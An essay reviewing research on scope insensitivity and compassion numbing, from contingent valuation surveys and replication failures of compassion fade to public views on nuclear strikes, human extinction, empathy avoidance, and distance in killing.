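Comparison can also change which problem seems more important. Kahneman and colleagues asked people about damage to coral reefs and about a rise in multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly. People who judged the reefs first expected more satisfaction from contributing (3.54) than people who judged the cancer first (2.84). The order reversed among people who judged a problem second, after considering the other, with 4.18 for the cancer and 3.24 for the reefs. Considered alone, the reef damage is serious for an ecological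 problem and the cancer is fairly minor for a public health problem, and people are reminded that they generally put human health first only when they compare the two.

Even when people can see that a number varies, they may not weigh it by how much they care about what is being counted. Kahneman and Ritov showed participants several animal species whose numbers had fallen by different amounts and let them put part of a $40 contribution towards restoring each one. Larger declines attracted more money, but the increase was about the same for popular and unpopular animals. Someone who loves dolphins should mind the difference between a small and a large decline more for dolphins than for a species they hardly care about. The participants instead seem to have treated the size of the decline as a separate reason to give.

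Joint evaluation has its own weakness. When a researcher puts two numbers side by side, participants can guess that the difference is supposed to matter, and few want to seem to have missed it. In a 2010 foreword to the bird study, the economist Kevin Boyle, who had worked on it, defended comparison by arguing that shoppers normally see the alternatives before they buy. He reports that surveys offering a choice between several options show more sensitivity to quantity, but may also overstate what people would really pay by a larger amount. News of disasters usually reaches people one event at a time, so the bird survey is closer than joint evaluation to the conditions in which they have to respond.

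### The dispute over scope tests

In 1993 a panel appointed by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which included the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow and the survey researcher Howard Schuman, judged that carefully conducted contingent valuation surveys could give courts a starting point for assessing damages, including nonuse values. But the panel wanted evidence that the answers responded adequately to the size of the harm. Economists turned this into the scope test, in which separate groups value a smaller and a larger good, and people must be willing to pay more for the larger one. The bird study was one of the few that the panel mentioned by name.

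The two sides set out their positions in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* the following year. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argued that survey answers do not measure economic preferences and that courts and governments should not use them. Hanemann (1994), in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation*, defended the method and blamed the flat results on poor surveys. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Desvousges and colleagues thank Hausman, McFadden and Schkade among the researchers who worked for Exxon, and Hanemann and Carson had worked on Alaska's survey.

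Defenders of the method had a good objection to the bird study. The booklets also gave the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the flyway: "much less than 1 percent" for 2,000 birds, "less than 1 percent" for 20,000 and "about 2 percent" for 200,000. Someone who wanted the species to survive but cared little about individual ducks could reasonably see no serious threat in any of these small shares and pay the same in each case. Desvousges and colleagues had included the percentages because people in an earlier study often worked them out themselves. The objection considerably weakens the best-known example of scope insensitivity, since respondents may have been thinking about the population rather than the number of birds killed.

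The wilderness and oil-spill results are harder to explain this way, since nobody told those participants that the larger harm was negligible. According to the oil-spill booklets, the centres would prevent 90 percent of the damage from small spills but 75 percent from large ones. People who attend to percentages, as Slovic's students did with airport safety, may therefore have valued the larger plan less.

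Kahneman and colleagues also rejected two explanations from standard economics. The first was that people offered the same amounts because they had no more to spend, but the offers were too small a part of their income for that. The second was that one clean lake served people as well as many, which would mean that polluters could satisfy the public by cleaning up a few lakes and leaving the rest dirty.

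Diamond proposed a stricter check, the adding-up test. What people would pay for two goods together should equal what they would pay for the first plus what they would pay for the second once they had the first, apart from the small effect of having already spent some money. Taken at face value, the bird survey implies that people would pay $80 to save the first 2,000 birds and $8 to save the other 198,000. A proper test needs another group, who are told that the first birds are already safe and asked what they would pay to save the rest.

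In 1997 Carson answered the critics with a list of more than thirty studies in which separate groups had offered significantly more for the larger good, and only a handful in which they had not. Two years later Kahneman and colleagues disputed one of Carson's own demonstrations, a survey about the effects of the pesticide DDT near Los Angeles harbour. People offered more to help four species than two, but the two were obscure fish and the four also included the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon, so respondents may have offered more because they cared about eagles. Counting studies also doesn't show how much more people offered, since even a very small increase can be statistically significant if enough people take part.

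This made the panel's word "adequately" important. When regulators proposed requiring only a statistically detectable difference, some of the panel's members objected that they had meant more than that, and suggested that "plausible" would have been a better word. In 2012 Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train argued that a study can pass the scope test without showing an adequate response. The economist John Whitehead replied in 2016 that researchers should report the scope elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which payments rise when the good grows by one percent. Economists can then debate whether a given elasticity is plausible, though theory doesn't predict an exact figure. More recently, researchers have also separated out respondents who ignore the amount of the good on offer, since failing to account for this group can make everyone else look less sensitive than they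 are.

For a good that grows many times over, the elasticity equals the exponent in Slovic's power curve, so we can compare the surveys. The average answers imply an exponent of about 0.02 for birds and 0.06 for wilderness areas, and the answers about British road injuries give 0.23. One of the strongest responses that Kahneman and colleagues cite comes from an unpublished study by Carson and Robert Mitchell on chlorinated drinking water, in which a risk 600 times larger raised payments from $3.78 to $15.23, an exponent of about 0.22. Carson could rightly call this sensitivity to scope because payments rose with the risk, and Kahneman could rightly call it insensitivity because they rose only about fourfold.

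Kahneman and colleagues wrote that the neglect of size is "neither universal nor absolute", so writers on AI risk who cite the bird study as proof that people ignore numbers overstate the evidence. In most of the studies, payments rise with the size of the problem, but much more slowly than the harm does. By the drinking-water figures, people would pay about twenty times as much to avoid a danger a million times greater. Some flattening is unavoidable, since nobody can pay a million times more than they pay now, but that limit cannot explain why people who offer $4 for a small risk offer only $15 for a much larger one.

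## Does response flatten, collapse or keep rising with the number of victims?

People in the payment surveys offered slightly more money when the harm was much greater. Anders thought that people do not respond at all to a large enough catastrophe. The difference matters most at death tolls far larger than experimenters normally use.

Suppose that one death arouses one unit of feeling. If feeling were proportional to the number of deaths, ten deaths would arouse ten units and the death of everyone alive would arouse eight billion. On the concave curve that Slovic uses for psychophysical numbing, with an exponent of 0.5, feeling grows with the square root of the number, so ten deaths arouse about three units. Anders never wrote down a curve, so anyone who wants to plot his view has to invent one. A formula that fits most of his remarks is

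F(N) = N · e^(−(N − 1)/10)

Here N is the number of deaths and e is about 2.718. Feeling rises up to ten deaths, which he thought was perhaps the most a person could imagine, and then falls so fast that a hundred deaths arouse only 1/200 as much feeling as one. The exact shape is arbitrary, but any curve that rises and then falls to nothing would give similar results.

| Deaths | Proportional | Concave (exponent 0.5) | Rising, then falling to nothing (Anders) |
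|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 316 | 0 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | about 89,000 | 0 |

To tell these curves apart, researchers would have to compare responses to one death, a few deaths and a great many. If 100,000 deaths move people less than ten do, the concave curve is wrong, and if they move people a great deal more, Anders is wrong. Experiments comparing one child with eight cannot settle this, because eight deaths arouse more feeling than one on all three curves (2.8 units on the concave curve and 4.0 on Anders's). If eight children really move people less than one child does, that supports only Slovic's later curve, which peaks at a single victim. On Anders's curve, 37 deaths arouse about as much feeling as one, so a researcher who compared only those two numbers would think the curve was flat.

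Researchers also measure different things. Sympathy ratings usually stop at 7, so someone who gives one child a 7 cannot go higher for eight. Donations depend on how much money the donor has available. A choice between two options shows which one people prefer but not by how much. People may also approve of a policy for reasons that have little to do with feeling. The same person could feel sorrier for eight children than for one, give the same amount in either case, and still pick the eight if asked to choose.

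### One child or eight, again

Most of the famous experiments on giving had small samples. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 results on whether people give more to an identified victim. It found an average correlation of 0.05, which means that identifying the victim accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in giving. The effect appeared reliably mainly when there was a single victim, or when the appeal asked for money and showed a photograph of a child who bore little blame for being poor. The appeal for Rokia, the girl from Mali in the 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, closely matched these conditions.

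Even 0.05 may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that worked. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reanalysed the same results, corrected for this bias, and estimated the average correlation at 0.002. They also ran a version of the 2007 experiment, registering their plan in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis after seeing the data. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists their attempt as failed. People who read about one hungry girl gave no more than people who read statistics. The identified victim accounted for 0.0 percent of the variation in giving, and the margin of error ruled out anything above 0.3 percent.

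The finding that one sick child raised more than eight also failed to replicate. Kogut and Ritov's original study with hypothetical gifts had about 120 participants. In a 2019 replication with 1,835 Americans, participants offered about the same amount to the single child as to the group of eight, whether or not they saw names and pictures. Reported distress did not differ either. Participants could offer at most $5 of imaginary earnings and offered about $3 on average, so many had little room to offer more for eight children. But this limit cannot explain why they did not offer more for the single child than for the group.

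*Helping one or helping many* (Butts et al., 2019) gives more support to compassion fade. It pooled 41 studies, covering 95 samples and 13,259 people, and found that people tended to help less when there were more victims. But a pooled average of published studies has the same weakness as Lee and Feeley's, and the large experiments since then have mostly found no decline.

The most awkward result for Slovic comes from a paper he co-authored. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022) reports an experiment in which 1,177 Americans read about either one child or eight children in Darfur and looked at their pictures for a minute. The researchers wanted to test a theory about why compassion collapses, but participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, and their mood fell further after seeing the eight. The number of children accounted for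 about 2 percent of the variation in compassion. When asked how much of an imaginary $25 they would give, participants offered slightly more for eight children, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Small studies still sometimes find that people give less when there are more victims. *The effects of embodying wildlife in virtual reality on conservation behaviors* describes an experiment in which 60 people watched a virtual reality appeal about either one sea turtle or seven. Those who saw one turtle gave $2.90 on average, and those who saw seven gave $1.86. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in their stated intention to donate. With about thirty people in each group, a few unusually large or small donations can easily produce a gap in giving like this.

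The refugee camp experiments have held up better, but only in part. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated the first two with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. In both repetitions of the water plane experiment, participants again thought the plane did more good in a small camp than in a large one. The other experiment, in which Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues had compared the water programmes with roads and jobs, gave the opposite result in all three repetitions. Participants preferred saving 4,500 people in the camp of 250,000 to saving 4,500 in the camp of 11,000.

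Ziano and colleagues suggest that how people made the comparison, their knowledge or their political ideology might explain the difference. Only the successful experiment used wording that drew attention to percentages. People's preference for helping a large share of a group has therefore held up better than the idea that they grow numb as the number at risk increases.

Compassion fade is much less certain than Slovic thought in 2007, but these results do not show that people respond to numbers properly. On the concave curve with an exponent of 0.5, eight children should arouse almost three times as much feeling as one, but in the largest experiments giving stayed nearly flat between one victim and eight. Mentioning more victims in an appeal probably won't reduce donations, but it won't raise them much either.

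### Two million dead in Mashhad

None of these experiments comes near the numbers that concerned Anders, but a YouGov survey by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino does. Participants read about an imaginary war between the United States and Iran. As The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* describes it, an American invasion had stalled after 10,000 soldiers had died. The president could press on to Tehran and lose 20,000 more American lives, or attack the city of Mashhad and deliberately kill civilians to shock the Iranian government into surrender. Each participant read about one of three attacks: a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill two million, or a conventional air attack that would kill 100,000.

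Sagan told an audience at Harvard that 60 percent of the public supported the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). A clear majority still approved when the death toll was two million (Stanford News, 2017). Approval can therefore have fallen by at most ten percentage points, although the death toll was twenty times higher. Sagan and Valentino concluded in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* that most Americans valued the safety of their own troops and victory in the war above the lives of millions of foreign civilians.

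This result would hardly have surprised Anders, but his stronger claim, that inhibitions shrink as the deed grows, implies that approval should rise with the number of deaths, and Sagan reported no such rise. The survey also did not ask about a strike that would kill only one or ten civilians, so it does not show that people find it easier to approve of killing many than of killing a few. The type of weapon did affect approval, since participants approved more often of the conventional attack than of the nuclear strike that killed the same number. This also fits poorly with Anders's view that the bomb was the weapon people had stopped fearing.

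Many of the participants may have had strong feelings. War on the Rocks quotes some of the reasons they gave, including that Iranians had celebrated the attacks of September 11, that Islam is "a religion of fanatics", and, from one participant, "Kill the cockroaches". These people approved because they hated those who would die, not because two million deaths were too many to picture. A hostile participant might not see a higher toll as a drawback.

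Less emotional reasoning could also produce a flat result. The smaller strike kills five Iranian civilians for each American soldier it saves, and the larger one kills a hundred. Someone who thought one American soldier was worth ten Iranian civilians would accept the smaller strike and refuse the larger. Someone who would never trade foreign lives for American ones would refuse both, and someone who cared only about Americans would accept both. The survey suggests that few people would draw the line between five and a hundred civilians per soldier. The others can look insensitive to numbers even though they decided on principle.

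Wording also affects the answers. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) repeated the question about conventional bombing of an Iranian city and added versions that mentioned law and ethics. They concluded that most Americans think it is wrong to target civilians, and that much depends on how the question is put and whether anyone raises the legal or moral issue. So the support that Sagan and Valentino found is a real answer to their question, but it may not predict what the public would say during a national argument about a real strike. It would be useful to know whether raising the law also makes people more sensitive to the difference between 100,000 deaths and two million.

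### When everyone dies

Extinction differs from other catastrophes in ways that a curve of response against deaths does not show. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and humanity might then have a very long future.

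If only the number of deaths matters, Parfit's majority is right by a wide margin. With eight billion people alive, the war that kills 99 percent kills 7.92 billion, which is 99 times the 80 million that killing everyone else would add. A concave curve makes the last 80 million seem even less important. With an exponent of 0.5, the first 7.92 billion deaths arouse about 200 times as much feeling as the last 80 million. On the curve for Anders, neither war arouses any feeling, so people wouldn't feel either difference.

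Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked the public a version of Parfit's question in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" and "a nuclear war" with "a catastrophe", and lowered the share killed from 99 to 80 percent to make a recovery more believable. The lower share also favored Parfit's view that the step to extinction is the greater difference. Going from 80 to 100 percent kills 1.6 billion people, a quarter as many as the first 6.4 billion, while going from 99 to 100 percent kills only a ninety-ninth as many as the first 99 percent. The researchers first asked people to rank the outcomes, then asked those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst which difference was greater. They counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80 and 100 percent over the difference between no catastrophe and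 80 percent.

Of the 213 British participants who gave the expected ranking in the plain version, 23 percent found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers then tried four other versions with other participants. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In another, it left people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third asked people to remember the long-term consequences and told them that humanity could recover from losing 80 percent of its people but would have no future after losing everyone. The last told people that humanity would reach a future without war, crime or sadness unless it went extinct.

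| Percentage finding extinction uniquely bad | British public | American public | Oxford students | People working to prevent extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility instead of death | 47 | 29 | not asked | not asked |
| Prompt about the long-term future | 50 | 39 | not asked | not asked |
| Splendid future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

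Among the public, answers to every other version of the question differed statistically significantly from answers to the plain one, except for the sterility version in the American sample, which narrowly missed significance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for those who die and therefore concentrate on immediate deaths. When nobody dies, or when the victims are zebras, people find it easier to notice that a whole species is ending. This differs from Anders's account, because the participants' concern for the victims was strong enough to distract them from the loss of the future.

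The prompt about the long term roughly doubled the share of participants who agreed with Parfit, without adding victims or vivid description. But it also told them that a world that had lost 80 percent of its people could recover, which they may not have believed before. Anyone who assumed that such a disaster would wipe out humanity anyway had good reason to see little difference between it and extinction. Asking participants to "remember to consider" the future also strongly hints at what the researchers have in mind. Even with the prompt, half of the British participants and 61 percent of the Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad.

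Almost all the people working to prevent extinction, recruited through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and related social media groups, agreed with Parfit without any prompt. But only 28 answered the plain question, and many had probably read the argument before. Their answers show that people who warn of extinction can think very differently from the public they address, even when both groups know how many would die.

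In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how bad human extinction would be, how likely it is, and how much they want done about it. About two thirds of Americans and 70 percent of a Chinese sample said it would be bad if humanity went extinct within a century, and between 6 and 9 percent said it would be good. The median American put the chance at 5 percent, close to the 6 percent found in a survey of 80 specialists, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 percent. These answers suggest that people can conceive of the end of humanity.

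When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society, 63 percent agreed. Another 251 ranked it against seven other issues, and on average it came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but above transport and car crashes. Comparing extinction with everyday problems lowered its importance here, whereas in the payment surveys, seeing two numbers side by side usually made people more sensitive to size. The ranks people gave extinction varied more than random ranking would produce, so many people must have put it near the top and many near the bottom.

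Participants also said how likely extinction would have to be to deserve first place, and the median answers were 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This group's median threshold for extinction was 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent for the others. Considering the city first made people more sensitive to scale, but it only halved their threshold, even though extinction would kill eight thousand times as many people.

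Yet their priorities hardly changed. When asked to divide limited resources between extinction and five ordinary issues on a scale from −3 to +3, they averaged 0.64 and the other participants averaged 0.54, a gap that chance could easily produce. In a further experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the likelihood of a disaster by its size did not change people's priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the likelihood of extinction from 12 percent to 5 percent.

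Coleman and colleagues think priorities may be fairly fixed, but they allow other explanations. People may care more about suffering now than about a risk to later generations, or may doubt that anyone knows which measures would work. Ninety-two percent of participants agreed that something could reduce the risk at least slightly, but they could still think a clinic would be a better use of the money. The participants came from online panels, so they may not be representative of the population in either country.

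### What would the right response be?

Calling a flat response a failure requires a view of the right response, and the people who complain about numbing disagree on what that is. Slovic's usual standard is that every life has equal value and that values add up. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* calls compassion fade troubling partly because it conflicts with such beliefs about how lives should be valued.

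The standard makes more sense for decisions than for feelings. Nobody could feel a hundred thousand times as much grief as they feel for one death, and nobody could get through the day if they did. But a person who is no sadder about 100,000 deaths than about ten, and who still votes, gives and argues as though the difference were enormous, has made no mistake that Slovic should object to.

Valuing lives equally does not always mean giving more when there are more victims. If $5 buys Rokia the same food whether or not millions of others are hungry, a donor is right to give the same in both cases. In the appeal for the sick children, the same total would save either one child or eight, so a gift to the group saved more lives for the same money, and giving the same to both was a mistake by Slovic's standard. Ziano's participants also made a mistake when they preferred to help the large refugee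 camp, since both programmes saved 4,500 people, although numbing would produce the opposite error.

The best defence of Slovic's standard is that most people accept it when they see the numbers together, as they did with the sick children and the medical treatments. Someone who gives the same amount to help one child as to help eight, but would choose the eight if offered both, is inconsistent by their own standard, and even critics who reject Slovic's arithmetic can accept that.

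Slovic also described a second standard, on which large losses count for more than their sum when they threaten the survival of a whole people. This is closer to Parfit's view, but Parfit's objection to a simple count of deaths concerns whom to count. Extinction is a little worse than losing 99 percent of people if we count only those alive now, but incomparably worse if we also count everyone who would otherwise have lived later. Schubert and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that humanity could have at least 10^16 future lives of normal length, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

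On Parfit's view, a response that levels off before extinction is the worst mistake, since it ignores nearly everything at stake. But someone who thinks that nobody is wronged by never being born can disagree with him without being numb. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, not far above the midpoint. People who answer no would not count the lost future lives, though they might still regret the loss of science, music or a family line. The long-term prompt changed some answers, so part of the public had probably not thought about the future at all. The rest had read about it and still held another view, and imagining the future more vividly would not necessarily change their minds.

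Anders denied that deaths can be added. The American philosopher John Taurek later made a similar argument in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He said that when five people die, nobody suffers five losses, so there is no larger loss to weigh against the loss of one life. He would have tossed a coin to decide whether to save one stranger or five. Most philosophers rejected this conclusion, and the people who chose seven children over one would reject it too.

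If deaths cannot be added, a person who feels no more about 100,000 deaths than about 10,000 has not made an arithmetic mistake. Anders could still say that this person has failed to mourn, because each of the 100,000 deserved to be mourned separately. Nobody could mourn that many people one by one, so everyone would fail without having made an error. His argument about extinction does not depend on numbers either. He feared that no human world would remain in which anyone could be remembered, and only the last death would bring that about. Like Parfit, he would have thought that most participants in the plain version of Schubert's survey had missed the point, but he needed no estimate of future lives to say so.

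Refusing to add up deaths leaves Anders without a reason to prefer the strike that kills 100,000 people in Mashhad to the one that kills two million, a problem he did not address. He would surely have wanted such a reason, and a weaker principle could have supplied it, that an outcome is worse if all the same people die and others die as well. This principle lets us say that more deaths are worse without saying how much worse, so it doesn't support a proportional curve or any other. By that standard, the Americans who approved of the larger strike as readily as the smaller one were making a mistake, but the principle doesn't determine how much lower their approval should have been.

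## Why response fails: limited capacity, self-protection or the way work is organised

People's response may hardly grow with the number of victims for several reasons, and researchers have to vary something other than that number to tell them apart. If people have a limited capacity for feeling, as Anders and Slovic thought, they should fail to respond regardless of what they want or stand to lose. If numbing is a defence, as Lifton concluded from his Hiroshima interviews, they should fail to respond most when feeling would be painful or expensive. If the organisation of work is to blame, as Anders also thought, the failure should be greatest among people who do one small step of a job and never see the result.

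Two more ordinary explanations don't involve numbness. People may not believe the danger is real, in which case good evidence should alarm them. Or they may think nothing they do would make a difference, in which case having a real say should rouse them. Several of these explanations could apply to the same person, so evidence for one seldom rules out the others.

### Feeling less when feeling costs money

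Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, tested limited capacity against self-protection as explanations. They suspected that people expect a large group's needs to overwhelm them or cost them money, and so stop themselves from feeling much. In a preliminary study, 61 students read about either one child or eight children from Darfur. Those who read about eight thought helping would be more expensive (4.47 against 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 7).

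In the first experiment, 120 students saw the same appeals. Cameron and Payne told half of them that they would later rate their feelings, and the other half that they would also say how much money they would donate. Students who expected only to rate their feelings had more compassion for eight children than for one. Students who expected the question about money had slightly less for eight, but chance alone would produce a drop at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The clearer result was that expecting that question lowered compassion for the eight children but made no significant difference to compassion for the single child. A fixed limit on feeling would apply whether or not students expected to be asked about donating.

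The second experiment showed sixty students one, four or eight children. The students, who all expected a question about donating, moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they were. They then filled in a questionnaire on how well they controlled their emotions, with items such as "When I'm upset, I have difficulty focusing on other things". Students who managed their emotions well were less upset when there were more children, but the number of children made no significant difference among those who managed them badly.

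The skilled students' distress about the eight children never built up as it did for one child, and Cameron and Payne concluded that they had prevented the feeling in advance rather than calmed down afterwards. This helps with a difficulty in Lifton's account of the general public, because people who have never felt much about a catastrophe could still be defending themselves against it.

In their third experiment, Cameron and Payne asked some of 112 students to look at the children in a detached way and told the others to let themselves feel whatever came. Detached students who saw eight children were less upset than those who saw one, while the other students showed no significant difference. So holding feelings back can produce the pattern, but this doesn't show that people hold them back when nobody tells them to. The evidence is also weaker than this result suggests, because among students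 who saw eight children, the detached ones were not significantly less upset than the others. Cameron and Payne got a significant result only by comparing the detached students who saw eight children with all the remaining students, including those who saw one child.

The large experiment in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, in which people felt more for eight children than for one, repeated the first of these experiments with about ten times as many participants. Telling participants to expect a donation request made no difference to the result. The researchers also found a possible flaw in the original design. Of the participants who had heard nothing about donating, 59 percent expected a request anyway, presumably because photographs of suffering children usually come with one. Of those who had been told, a third did not expect it. When the researchers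 grouped people by what they actually expected, those who expected a request felt more compassion. They should have felt less if people suppress compassion to avoid the cost of donating.

Slovic, one of these researchers, had a stake in the result because he had his own theory, but the team used the original materials and wrote that limited capacity and self-protection are compatible. They did not repeat the second and third experiments, which are both small and now provide most of the evidence for self-protection. The second divided sixty students into three groups.

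### Empathy as hard work

Cameron has since proposed a less dramatic reason why people avoid feeling, which is that it takes effort. In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019) had online participants choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. Both decks led to a photograph of a person, such as a child refugee, and neither involved a request for money. If participants chose one deck, they described the person's age and gender. If they chose the other, they tried to feel what the person was feeling and wrote about that.

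Across 11 studies with 1,204 people, participants chose the deck that called for empathy rather than detachment about 35 percent of the time. They avoided it as much for happy faces as for angry or sad ones, so distress was not the only reason. In one study of hypothetical choices about pay, participants on average valued $1.61 for the detached task as much as $2 for the empathic one.

Cameron and colleagues then falsely told some participants that they were better at empathising than 95 percent of other people. These participants no longer avoided the feeling deck. In two studies they chose it 48 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 22 and 33 percent among people told they were average. If the avoidance came from a fixed limit on feeling, praise should not have removed it. But each photograph showed a single person, so the studies concern people's willingness to feel at all and not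 what happens when there are many victims.

*To empathize with a group or an individual?* (Moche, Noryd and colleagues, 2025) tested groups as well as individuals. Its 296 American participants chose the feeling deck 34 percent of the time when the photographs showed one person and 53 percent of the time when they showed several. If larger numbers made people avoid feeling, participants should have chosen that deck less often for groups. However, nobody in the photographs was suffering, and participants found a group harder to describe than a single face, which made the detached task less appealing.

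The size of the avoidance also varies from one sample to another. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, 65 people, some of them with brain injuries, chose the feeling deck 45 percent of the time, which could be due to chance. They avoided empathy more clearly when another version of the task asked them to judge how a picture would make someone else feel. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* reports avoidance on both versions in about 40 people, again weaker on the feeling version.

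Motives also affect whether people empathize. In a conference poster, *Prosocial Motivations to Empathize*, Toledo, Cameron and Brown (2025) report that people in a group encouraged to think of others chose empathy more often than people in a self-focused group. According to *Empathy at the Gates*, people make the effort to empathize more readily for relatives. A newspaper reader who feels nothing about a distant famine may therefore be declining an effort they would make for a cousin, which is close to the laziness that Anders suspected.

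### Killing with a button

Anders's example of the button changes both the method of killing and the number of victims, and researchers have mostly studied the method.

In a well-known philosophical puzzle, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. In 2009, Joshua Greene and colleagues gave people different versions of the story. About three in ten approved of pushing the man, but about six in ten approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by flipping a switch. The switch's distance from the man made little difference, and about as few people approved of pushing him with a pole as with bare hands. Using their own muscles put people off. A replication in 45 countries, published in 2022, found the same aversion to physical force in every cultural region.

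Anders was therefore right that a button makes killing easier to accept. But this happens even with a single victim, whom anybody can picture, so his concept of the supraliminal is not needed to explain it.

Answers to such puzzles are a poor guide to behaviour. In a 2018 Belgian study, students chose whether to redirect an electric shock from five mice to one (no mouse was actually shocked), and their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict their choices. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s come closer to real conduct, because he told participants that they were giving a stranger painful shocks. When the victim was in another room, 26 of 40 men went on to the highest voltage. When participants had to force the victim's hand onto the shock plate, 12 of 40 did.

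Milgram's victim was also always one man. The closest evidence on the effect of numbers is still Sagan and Valentino's survey about bombing Iran, in which approval did not rise with the death toll.

Military drone crews offer a test outside the laboratory because they kill from thousands of miles away, often by pressing a button. If distance produced what Anders called infernal innocence, they should be untroubled. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the health records of 709 drone pilots in the US Air Force with those of 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft (Psychiatric News, 2013). The drone pilots had 60 percent more mental health problems, Time reported, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for age, number of deployments, time in service and earlier problems. Only three drone pilots had a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder, too few to support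 any comparison.

Both groups of pilots had fewer recorded problems than the Air Force as a whole. Kieffer and Stahlman found the same for both kinds of pilot in records up to 2019. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 41 Israeli drone operators, most of whom had watched battlefield scenes. The operators' average depression and anxiety scores were well below the level for a diagnosis.

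The drone evidence is thus less damaging to Anders than the popular image of the traumatised operator suggests, but it doesn't prove him right either. The Air Force selects healthy people as pilots, and a pilot who admits to distress may lose the right to fly. Medical records also don't measure remorse, and the comparison didn't separate pilots who had fired weapons from those who had only watched. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, reports more guilt and shame among crews who carry out strikes than among those who only do surveillance. It is weak support, however, because it contradicts itself on whether drone crews suffer more or less post-traumatic stress than combat troops.

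Otto had expected drone pilots to do worse than other pilots, and her explanation of why they might is useful whatever the true rate. "They witness the carnage," she said, according to Kelly in *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*, whereas other pilots leave as soon as they can. A drone operator may watch one house for days, see the family who live there, and then see what the missile did. The operator is much farther away than any bomber crew, but the victims are few and visible. If drone operators do feel guilt, that fits Anders's view that a person's inhibitions depend on being able to picture the result, rather than on physical distance from it.

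The crew that bombed Hiroshima saw a flash and a cloud. Paul Tibbets, the pilot, said until the end of his life that he had no regrets, because the bomb had shortened the war and saved lives. His lack of regret sounds like the innocence Anders described, but soldiers who have killed one enemy at close range also give such reasons. His calm may therefore come from his belief about the war and have little to do with the size of the explosion.

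### Doing one step of the job

Milgram also ran a version that resembles the divided labour Anders complained about. The participant only read out the test questions, and somebody else pressed the shock switch. In this version 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end, compared with 26 of 40 who gave the shocks themselves. In a 1974 study in Australia by Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann, people who passed on the orders obeyed more often than people who carried them out.

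Dividing the work did weaken people's inhibition against doing harm, as Anders argued, even with a single victim. But Milgram's assistants were in the same room as the shock machine and heard the victim's protests, so they were aware of more than their own part. They seem to have thought that the person at the switch was responsible. Anders's idea that specialists cannot see the final product suggests showing it to them, but making them answerable for it might achieve more.

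When Gina Perry and colleagues went through the records of Milgram's obedience experiments, they found that participants who really believed the victim was in pain were less likely to obey. Some who seemed callous may have correctly suspected that the shocks were fake.

### Disbelief and powerlessness

When a danger is uncertain, disbelief explains a good deal of the failure to respond. The typical American in the study by Coleman and colleagues thought extinction much less likely than it would have to be to become their top priority. One can argue that they set this probability threshold absurdly high, but this would be a criticism of their values, because they had not overlooked the danger.

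The people in Fiske's surveys believed in the danger but seldom worried about it, so disbelief can't explain the calm of the early 1980s. Powerlessness is a better explanation.

The laboratory evidence on powerlessness is mixed. Cameron and Payne asked their students whether they would make a difference in helping the children, and the answers did not depend on how many children there were. They also found no sign that students felt more distant from eight children or left more of the responsibility to others. But these results come from two questions put to 120 people about a charity appeal, where anybody can do something, unlike in nuclear strategy. In 2012 Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay reported that people who felt they did not understand a social problem, such as the economy or the energy supply, relied more on the government to deal with it, trusted it more and avoided learning about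 the problem. They avoided it most when the problem seemed urgent.

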